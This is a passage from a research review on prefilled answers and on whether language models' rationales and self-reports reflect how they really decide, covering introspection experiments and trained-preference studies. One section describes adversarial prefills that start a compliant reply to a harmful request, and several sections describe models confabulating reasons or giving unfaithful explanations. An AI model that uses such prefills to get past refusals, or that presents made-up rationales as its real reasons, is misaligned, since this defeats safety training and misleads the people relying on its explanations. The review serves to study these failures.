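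Tsui counted corrections and did not study rationales. Still, his results mean that a researcher should not take a model's failure to correct an answer as agreement with it. A model that continues after "Reject, because" might have corrected the rejection if a user had proposed it. A correction is probably even less likely after "because", which leaves the model in the middle of a sentence, whereas Tsui's models could start a new one.

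### Reasoning backwards from a given answer

Some developers deliberately have a model write reasoning for an answer it is given. They may have a large set of questions with good answers but no reasoning, and want the reasoning as training data. The model receives the question and answer in its prompt and writes steps that lead from one to the other. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of how much the given answer shapes these steps.

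Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It excludes words that were already in the question and gives more weight to rare words.

Trajectory anchoring compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view. With x for the question, a for the given answer and z₁, …, z_T for the tokens of the reasoning, it is

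(1/T) · Σₜ [H(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) − H(zₜ | x, a, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)].

Here H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is zero when one token is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely. A high score means the answer made the reasoning much easier to predict as the model went along.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and asks how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, it is

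[ℓ(a | x, z) − ℓ(a | x)] / [−ℓ(a | x)],

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the reasoning does not help at all, and 1 means that it makes the answer certain.

To reduce anchoring, Peng and colleagues told a small Qwen3 model not to reveal the answer until the end. They rescaled the scores, using reasoning written without the answer as the low reference point and the answer itself as the high one. Lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5, an increase that checking only for words copied from the answer would have missed. They compare the instruction to telling someone not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. Having the model first outline its steps in abstract terms worked better, lowering trajectory anchoring to 33.3.

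Reasoning written this way can look sound and still make poor training data. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on such reasoning. Peng and colleagues also blame the training questions, which included little mathematics of that kind.

Anyone with an open model could compute trajectory anchoring for the rationales that follow "Approve, because" and "Reject, because". However, the score would measure dependence on the supplied answer, not unfaithfulness. For example, "The postcode is favoured" is easier to predict once the approval is in the context, even though it is the correct explanation for the loan model. Probabilistic anchoring has a similar limitation, because a good explanation should make the answer easier to predict.

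### When the supplied answer is the model's own

The objection that a model will justify an answer it did not choose is weaker when the researcher prefills the answer the model gave unaided. If the model approved an application, something in the application led it to do so, and it could give that true reason after "Approve, because" but would have no true reason to give after "Reject, because".

But the model may still make up its reason on the spot. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks for the number. Suppose the software picks the most probable token at every step until the final reply, and samples that reply at random. Everything before the final reply is then identical in every run, but the model can give a different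 number each time, so it can't have settled on those different numbers beforehand. Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. A loan decision differs in that the approval depended on the postcode whether or not anyone asked about it. But the model may be putting together the words after "because" for the first time, so the warning applies to them.

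The approval may not have been much of a choice either. Shkolnikov points out that random sampling can produce an answer to which the model assigned a lower probability than the alternative. Taking the most common of many answers largely avoids this. But if an applicant gets "Approve" in 55 runs and "Reject" in 45, it makes little sense to call only one of them the model's own answer. Wu's models accepted more false reports when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if it went against the human preference recorded in the dataset, which is only a rough guide to how unsure the model was.

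A model that chose "Approve" could defend it better than "Reject" without knowing anything more about why it approved. The bias that Kumaran and colleagues found could explain the difference, since Gemma was also more confident when its own answer was visible. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, likewise found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own turn, and most leniently when they really produced it.

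An explanation that sounds frank does not show self-knowledge either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged which answer came from a teenager, learned the truth and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more often than any other model, and in the passages the researchers read, it was describing its own reasoning. But in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence.

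People also give wrong explanations for choices they did make. Wu cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They talked about differences between the stockings. Similarly, a loan model might approve an applicant because of their postcode and then write about income.

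## Does the model notice that its words were supplied?

A model that continues from "Reject, because" can finish the sentence and then argue for approval. The text then no longer explains the rejection, so a researcher who counts its reasons as reasons for rejecting will get the wrong result. A model may also continue without objecting but say, when asked, that it did not write the opening words. Wang and colleagues measured both reactions. They call a model's ability to tell supplied text from its own output "prefill awareness".

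### Detecting supplied text and resisting it

A model that disowns a prefilled confession to a crime may simply be refusing harmful content. To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues used 1,527 harmless choices, such as independent or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those where the model picked the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

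The researchers then supplied text in one of three places. In some trials, they began the visible reply with about 25 words that favoured one option and broke off mid-sentence. This is the closest of the three to an answer prefill. In others, they supplied unfinished reasoning. Claude does not accept text in its real reasoning block, so they put it after a visible thinking tag in Claude's reply. In the rest, they inserted a complete earlier answer, and the user then asked for one final choice.

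The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. They measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position differed from the supplied one.

When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of cases, depending on the placement. It never disowned a reply that it had really written. The researchers combine the two kinds of error in a single score:

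balanced accuracy = (share of supplied texts detected + share of genuine texts accepted) / 2.

Claude scored 67.6% at detecting supplied reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing, and it resisted the reasoning in 48.6% of trials. It often did one without the other, in proportions that depended on where the reasoning was placed.

| Where the researchers put the text | Claude detected it but kept to its position | Claude left its position without detecting it |
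|---|---|---|
| Start of the visible reply | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

At the start of the visible reply, then, Claude quite often continued in line with an opening that it would disown if asked.

Four of the eight models in the study, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never detected anything. But the researchers had excluded models that don't reliably continue prefills. One screening test used the opening "I prefer coffee because I", and a model failed if it started a new reply instead of continuing the sentence. Resistance may be more common among the models that failed.

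Claude detected prefills less often in every condition when the researchers asked only "was every word in your previous turns actually written by you?", without mentioning prefills. It detected them more often when it could reason before answering, and under the strongest questioning it detected 95% of the supplied reasoning. The rate would probably be lower for "Approve, because", because in 97% of the cases where Claude detected supplied reasoning, its explanation cited an odd structure, usually the visible thinking tag, which it rarely produces for casual questions.

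Models seldom mention, without being asked, that their words were supplied. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in longer conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement, and only rarely.

### Why style affects detection and preference affects resistance

Supplied text can differ from a model's own in how it is written and in what it argues for. To separate these differences, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the supplied texts while keeping the same arguments and choice. They report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is how much a change multiplies those odds.

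For Claude Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73, which would raise a 10% chance to 34%. Arguing against Claude's preference multiplied them by only 1.74, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4, which would raise a 2% chance to 40%. Rewording made little difference to resistance.

The two measures involve different tasks. When a model is asked who wrote a text, the style of the text is relevant evidence. Continuing a reply doesn't require the model to judge who wrote it, and a model with a stable preference may drift back to that preference whoever wrote the opening. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish this drift from resistance that comes from recognising the prefill. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Rewording had no effect on detection by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and that detection depended on the choice the text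 argued for.

In one trial, Claude resisted the supplied opening. Claude preferred text labels on folders, but the opening praised colour-coding for helping people and broke off mid-sentence at "in ways that text labels simply". Claude completed the sentence with "cannot match" and went on, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". A loan model could similarly continue "Reject, because" with "the debt is high. Actually, I would approve this applicant". Someone who analysed only the first sentence would record debt as the reason for the rejection and miss that the model withdrew the rejection in the next sentence.

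About 70% of Claude's resisting continuations at the start of the visible reply contained a word that signaled a change of direction, such as "actually" or "honestly". About a quarter drifted back without any such sign, so a keyword search would miss them.

These results give another reason to prefill the answer that the model gave unaided, since the text then no longer conflicts with the model's preference. But the model may still recognise from the style that the text was prefilled.

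### Checking a word against an earlier plan

Any careful reader can notice an unusual style, but a model might also have evidence that no reader has, from the activations it computed before the supplied words. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you know directly but others must infer from your behaviour. For a model, the term means an ability to report facts about itself that no one could infer from the input alone.

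In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model notices that a single word was supplied. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude typically said it was an accident.

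Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations over the sentence before the prefilled word. The pattern was Claude's activations when someone asked it about bread, minus its average activations for other words. With the pattern added, Claude said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case it began such an explanation, found it bizarre and withdrew it.

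The visible text was the same in both versions, so the change in verdict must have come from the activations. Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Adding the pattern for the prefilled word reduced disowning more than adding the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding it after the prefill, over the user's question, had no similar effect. Claude could still copy out the original sentence, so the added pattern had not erased it.

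Lindsey concludes that Claude consults its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. The same result shows that this check can give the wrong answer. Lindsey put "bread" in the reply in both versions, but when Claude's earlier activations matched the word, Claude said it had intended it and confabulated an explanation.

*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that an intervention can change a model's report about an internal state without acting through that state. In Lindsey's experiment, the added pattern might only have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply when Claude reconsidered it. Claude would then be using altered activations without consulting any record of what it had planned to say. Claude's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out.

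G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in an open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled "Haggis is". They also instructed the model to report afterwards whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They then replaced the stored information that attention reads at the user's question with information from a different question, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

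In five topics where the model had reliably detected prefills, this swap largely stopped it from doing so. The probability it gave to the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight topics the researchers tried, the swap also made the model report a prefill when it had freely chosen the food itself.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer, just before the verdict. So the model seems to compare its answer with its earlier plan only when it has to report on a prefill. It could write a whole rationale after "Reject, because" without making that comparison.

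A prefill that departs from the plan can still affect what the model writes. In all eight topics, Llama's next-token probabilities were more spread out after such a prefill than when the same words followed a question that called for them. G. and Lindsey traced this to a different mechanism from the one behind the verdict. They also warn that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. If loan decisions work the same way, rationales after "Reject, because" may vary more than those after "Approve, because", simply because the opening was unexpected.

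### Text in the assistant's turn counts as the model's own

A prefill's position in the assistant's turn is a strong cue that the model wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant's version from the other two. Seven of those models could also say that they had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the message was in its own turn and at most 0.07 elsewhere.

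The model claimed a message as its own based on the label on the turn, whether or not it had generated the message. Li and colleagues confirmed this by editing activations in six of the models that recognised their own turns. Removing the activation pattern that marks the assistant's turn made the models stop claiming their own messages, and adding it to users' messages made them claim some of those messages.

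This helps explain why models so often accept prefilled words. The label marks the words as the model's own, and only a mismatch in style, content or plan suggests otherwise. The prefill "Approve, because" creates few such mismatches if the model was going to approve anyway.

### How far the criticism of introspection research reaches

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have credited models with introspection too readily. They require a report to show privileged access, which means that it depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own states instead of merely reacting to them. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold,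 which could be highly accurate without monitoring anything.

Singh and colleagues tested the first condition on work by Ji-An and colleagues and by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In those studies, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the numerical form of the input words, before the model's layers process them. These classifiers did as well as the models or better, so the models' success did not require privileged access.

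Singh and colleagues tested a different experiment of Lindsey's, not the one with prefilled words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might have injected a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's original result replicated in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. Even when the researchers added an option to report manipulation through the prompt, the models could not distinguish it from injection. Their reports may therefore reflect only that something was unusual.

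Singh and colleagues did not test the prefill experiment, and most of their evidence does not apply to it. A classifier that saw only the input could not explain Lindsey's result, because the input never changed. A general sense that something was unusual would not explain it either, because the effect depended on whether the added pattern matched the prefilled word. The injected-thought and prefill experiments may well involve different mechanisms, since Claude was most sensitive to injected thoughts about two-thirds of the way through its layers, while the most effective layer in the prefill experiment was just past halfway.

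*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also found a difference. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injected-thoughts test on two large open models. In one version, they prefilled an out-of-place word such as "Bread" as the model's acknowledgement of the instructions. When they injected nothing, neither model reported an injected thought, despite the odd word in its own turn.

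The condition of second-order computation applies to the prefill experiment. A simple mechanism that compared the prefilled word with earlier activations could produce Lindsey's result without representing those activations as a plan. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate such a representation.

For prefilled rationales, this dispute matters less than what the check can reveal, which is at most whether a word matched what the model was about to write. A loan model could correctly report that it had not been about to write "Reject" without detecting that the postcode had led it towards "Approve". Lederman and Mahowald's experiments show that a model can detect something without describing it correctly. When Qwen3-235B correctly reported an injected thought but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time.

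### Prefilled harmful replies

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They prefilled the start of a compliant reply to a harmful request, let the model continue, and then asked it Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended, even though a harmful reply should be easy for a safety-trained model to disown.

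The models did not necessarily recognise the other 74.7% as prefilled, because models sometimes disown ordinary replies too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the claim rate for prefilled replies from the rate for ordinary ones. Qwen3-14B did best, claiming about 87% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The smallest models showed little difference or claimed the prefilled replies more often.

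When models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety rules or said that they had not intended it. Their ability to distinguish prefilled replies from ordinary ones also depended heavily on the mechanism that makes them refuse. Suppressing that mechanism in six models nearly eliminated the difference in how they responded to the two kinds of reply, although suppressing random patterns also reduced it in some of them. So the models may have been reacting to the harm in a reply as much as to its origin. With harmless prefills unrelated to the request, the Qwen models showed almost no difference, but the Gemma models still showed one. A harmless prefilled loan decision might therefore go unnoticed in one family of models but not in another.

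Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Three Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always answered no, whether or not the reply was prefilled. Qwen3-14B would appear to have no prefill awareness if judged by this question alone.

### Wording a prefill

None of these studies measured whether a model notices a prefill that consists only of its answer and the word "because". Still, their results suggest copying the model's answer exactly from the unaided run, including capital letters, punctuation and formatting, and inspecting the raw text that the model receives. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, software had inserted hidden tags into some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

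A prefill should contain only what is necessary. When Claude explained why it had disowned the start of a visible reply, it often cited experiences or tastes it would not normally claim to have. It might object to "Approve, because I have a good feeling about" for the same reason. Even a short prefill may be noticed, though, since G. and Lindsey's model detected prefills of only 4 to 15 tokens when they conflicted with its plan.

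Warning the model in advance is a bad idea if the aim is to collect rationales. A warning about prefills raised Claude's resistance by between 17 and 45 percentage points. In the earlier-turn placement, it also raised the false-positive rate for resistance on untampered trials from 1% to 12%. To measure detection, a researcher can save the rationale first and then question the model in a copy of the conversation. The researcher should word the questions in more than one way and also ask them about replies the model wrote itself.

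Finally, the researcher should let each continuation run long enough to show a reversal, and count reversals separately. In the invented loan figures used earlier, 68 of 100 continuations after "Reject, because" gave income as a reason. If 20 of the 100 reversed and argued for approval, all citing the good income, only 48 of the remaining 80, or 60%, would cite income as a reason to reject. The comparison between "Approve, because" and "Reject, because" would then change from 70% against 68% to 70% against 60%, even though the model's text was the same.

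## When the decision rule is known, do models report it?

The most direct way to check a rationale is to train a model to follow a known rule and see whether it reports that rule. Most such studies ask the model about its rule directly, but *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used answer prefills such as "yes, because". These prefills revealed little about a model's rule unless training had also taught the model to explain it. The studies that used direct questions suggest some reasons why.

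### Stating simple text rules

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) showed models short lists of words labelled "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the list contains "lizard". Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule. After seeing dozens of labelled examples, a model had to label a new list or identify the rule, either by choosing between two descriptions or by stating it in its own words. The researchers did not prefill an answer.

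A model that labels well may still be following a slightly different rule, so the researchers also tested lists they had altered, for example by changing a word's case or replacing it with a synonym. OpenAI's GPT-3 needed further training, or fine-tuning, to label reliably. It then labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered lists correctly for ten kinds of rule, but in 200 attempts it never stated one of these rules correctly in its own words. When it only had to choose between two descriptions, it did better than chance on six of the ten. For rules of the form "does not start with the word W", it chose the right description 8% of the time.

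Fine-tuning GPT-3 on correct statements of the other rules helped little. The model still scored zero on seven of the ten rules, and its best score was 40%. Its wrong statements often named the right word. For example, when the rule was that the list ends with "sharp", it wrote that the list contains "sharp" and a noun. A researcher who checked only which features a rationale mentions would have marked that as correct.

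GPT-4 did much better, even without fine-tuning. On the three kinds of rule it labelled best, it always chose the right description, and it stated the rule correctly in its own words 72% of the time. But the task was to identify the pattern behind the labels in the prompt, which a careful reader could do from the examples, so these results show that GPT-4 can infer a rule from examples, not that it can report how it makes its own decisions. Testing self-report requires a rule that the model follows but the prompt doesn't reveal.

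### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, met this requirement by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly named after well-known characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100 and scored each option as

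score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, scaled by that attribute's range. The character always chose the option with the higher score. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then measured which weights each model had actually learned. They had it make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best predict a series of two-way choices. Apart from a constant, the fitted equation is

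log[P(A) / P(B)] = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅,

where dᵢ is the scaled difference between options A and B on attribute i. The recovered weights correlated with the original random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked it to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They told it not to state its choice and did not prefill the reply. They averaged ten reports per character and compared them with the recovered weights.

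| Reports compared with the weights used in choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further fine-tuning on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights had to be random because a model could otherwise succeed by common sense. Most buyers like large, quiet homes, so a model could report that preference without knowing anything about its own choices. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The fine-tuning was imperfect, so the models might have kept some common-sense preferences, which they could then report correctly by common sense. The first row of the table shows that this effect was negligible. The original models had the same common sense, but their reports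 barely correlated with the fine-tuned models' preferences.

A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights it used (0.54² ≈ 0.29). The best human result that Plunkett and colleagues cite is a correlation of about 0.80.

They also leave open how the models produced accurate reports. Fine-tuning a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly without inspecting its own decisions. The reports contain information that was not in the prompt, which is one condition for privileged access, but critics would also want evidence that the model represents its own states.

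### Training models to report

For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also helped with preferences the researchers had not installed. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could explain some of this agreement, because these preferences had not been randomised.

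Other researchers have improved self-reports through training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuning raised the correlation between a model's predictions of each factor's influence and the factor's actual influence from near zero to over 0.66. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether a hint such as "Hint: A" would change the answer to a multiple-choice question, and concluded that explicit fine-tuning is essential for faithful explanations of decision rules. That conclusion seems too strong, because Plunkett and colleagues' models reported their weights moderately well before anyone trained them to.

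Plunkett and colleagues kept the choice out of the conversation so that the model could not infer its weights from it. An answer prefill such as "A, because" would weaken this design by revealing the choice. Suppose the options differ by the same scaled amount on every attribute, and someone guesses that Macbeth likes whatever the chosen condo has more of. For any one attribute, that guess would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who hadn't seen the choice. A researcher should therefore give the original model the same prefilled choices and measure how often its rationales are right by inference alone.

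### Correct weights can still mislead

Suppose someone asked the loan model for its weights and it correctly reported 0.6 for the postcode, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for low debt. The correlation between the reported weights and the actual ones would be 1. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the postcode alone decides every case. But a list of weights leaves out the threshold, so an applicant who read it might well think that a good income could make up for the wrong postcode.

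The correlation can also be high when the reported weights imply a different decision rule. If the model reported 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 instead, the correlation would still be 0.97, but applying those weights with the same threshold would give the wrong decision for two of the eight kinds of applicant. An applicant with only the favoured postcode would score 0.45 and be rejected, while one with a good income and low debt who lives elsewhere would score 0.55 and be approved.

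The score also depends on how the researcher measures the true weights. A logistic regression on the model's answers to all eight kinds of applicant would give income and debt no weight, because neither ever changes an answer. The accurate report of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then score only 0.92, while a report that only the postcode matters would score 1. This is less of a problem in Plunkett and colleagues' task, where attributes take many values and even a lightly weighted one can decide a close choice.

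A prefill such as "Approve, because" prompts a model to give the reason for one decision, whereas weights describe many decisions. If two condos have the same floor area, floor area can't explain why Macbeth chose one of them, even if he gives it a lot of weight. In a single choice, an attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute, wᵢdᵢ.

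### Learning to choose before learning to report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models, which let them save copies during training and examine the activations. They measured decision performance as the correlation between the random weights and those recovered from the model's choices, and faithfulness as the correlation between the recovered weights and the reported ones. They prefilled the start of each report with only an empty reasoning block and the characters `{"`, which fixed the format without supplying an answer.

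After training, models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest had been somewhat faithful, probably because their choices and their reports both followed common sense. Training on random preferences removed this agreement between choices and reports, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

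They then adjusted the training settings for the largest model. An early copy scored 0.82 on decision performance but only 0.25 on faithfulness. A later copy scored 0.92 on decision performance and 0.83 on faithfulness, although the training data contained no reports. Judged only by their choices, the two copies would have looked fairly similar.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues examined where each copy stored the preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence. Fine-tuning had added small sets of weights, called adapters, to every layer, and the researchers removed these layer by layer. The later copy lost its preferences when they removed adapters five or six layers earlier than in the first copy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for the mechanisms that produce descriptions to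 use it.

They tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and did not report faithfully after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful, while training only later layers left faithfulness around zero or below. Google's Gemma-4 31B also stored preferences early when its reports were faithful, but it did not learn to choose before it learned to report.

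These results complicate the argument that a prefilled rationale can draw on activations from the loan application. At each layer, a new token can use only what earlier tokens had computed by that layer. If the model works out the effect of the postcode in its late layers, few layers remain to put that effect into words.

Skipping the reasoning may also hide what a model could report. When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before reporting, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training instead of collapsing early. This was a single training run, and the model may have inferred the weights by imagining choices. Still, an answer prefill in the visible reply would prevent such reasoning.

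### Comparing how a model decides and how it reports

A report can be accurate by luck, or because the model learned it separately from the behaviour it describes. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if the process it describes caused the report. Sherburn and colleagues had suggested looking for evidence of this by checking whether a model uses the same internal parts to apply a rule and to state it.

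Atkinson and colleagues did so with attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a model contributes to an output. Researchers could switch off each part in turn and observe the effect, but that would be slow for thousands of parts. Attribution patching instead uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part would change the output. The researchers turned an adapter up from off to on in seven steps and gave each part s the score

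score(s) = (1/7) · Σₖ cₛ(k) · gₛ(k).

Here cₛ(k) is what the part contributes at step k, and gₛ(k) is the gradient with respect to that contribution. The output is how far the model's predictions are from those it makes with the adapter fully on.

Scoring every part once for choosing and once for reporting gives two lists of numbers, u and v. Their attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

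similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if the two tasks rely on the parts in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

The researchers applied this measure to 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early, unfaithful copy and the other from the later, faithful one. All the models chose well. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

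Gradients only estimate effects, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, which supports the idea that the two tasks share a mechanism.

The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a score can't reliably classify a single model as faithful or unfaithful. Every faithful model also started from the later copy and every unfaithful one from the early copy, so the starting points may explain some of the difference. Another test avoided this problem by comparing the 100 characters within the early copy alone. Characters with higher similarity tended to have more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

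With an open model, a researcher could measure how similar the model's internal computation is when it chooses "Approve" and when it names the postcode after "Approve, because". High similarity would suggest that the decision and the rationale had a common source, which the researcher can't learn from the rationale's wording.

### Explaining a classifier the model was taught to imitate

A model can also learn to explain a rule correctly without following it. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained five open models to imitate simple classifiers, including a fictional procedure for approving mortgages. Each model learned to give only a decision after the command "ANSWER" and a step-by-step explanation after "EXPLAIN". A mortgage explanation checked things like income and debt in turn and ended with the decision. Each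 model generated the answer and the explanation without the other in its context, so the researchers could check whether the two agreed.

The models' explanations often did not match their answers. One classifier was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests in which each result determines the next test. With a tree seven levels deep, answers and explanations agreed only 44% to 51% of the time, about as often as chance. The models had learned to describe the tree correctly, and their explanations reached its decision in at least 97% of cases, but their answers did so only about half the time. On the simpler mortgage task, answers and explanations agreed 82% to 88% of the time.

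The models' answers and explanations agreed almost perfectly once the models first wrote a short reasoning sequence and based both on it. When Cahlik and colleagues altered decisions in this sequence for one model, nearly all the changes carried over to both the answer and the explanation.

Prefilling the answer would make this comparison useless, because a model can write an explanation that fits a decision it would not have made on its own. The researcher would instead have to check each step of the explanation against the rule that determines the model's answers.

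### Prefilled rationales for a known rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on randomly generated decision trees. The models decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a situation involved a policy violation. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's price and condition, but a model's rule used only one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time.

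Some models learned only to answer yes or no. Others also learned to add a true rationale after the answer, and a third group learned to add a false one, based on a different tree that used none of the same fields. The researchers elicited a rationale by prefilling the model's own answer and "because", then taking the next ten tokens at temperature 0.

They judged the rationales by how much they helped another model work out the rule. GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with their answers, either with or without the rationales, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The researchers also checked which fields GPT-5.1 had named, using the score

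F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of named fields that belong to the true rule and recall is the share of the true rule's fields that GPT-5.1 named.

| What the model learned | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with rationales | F1 without rationales | F1 with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.0% | 76.4% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Answers and true rationales | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 80.5% |
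| Answers and false rationales | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% |

The models that learned only answers are the best test of whether a prefill can reveal a rule that nobody taught the model to explain. Their rationales helped little, if at all, given margins of error of about two percentage points for each accuracy figure and about four for each F1 score. Zhong and colleagues describe these rationales as mostly empty or confabulated. One model recommended every used car and rejected every new one, but wrote nothing after "yes, because".

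True rationales clearly helped. However, the same prefill also elicited the false rationales from models that followed their real rules just as reliably. After "because", each model gave whatever explanation it had learned. The models with true rationales may have learned the rule and its explanation as two separate skills, as Cahlik and colleagues' models apparently did.

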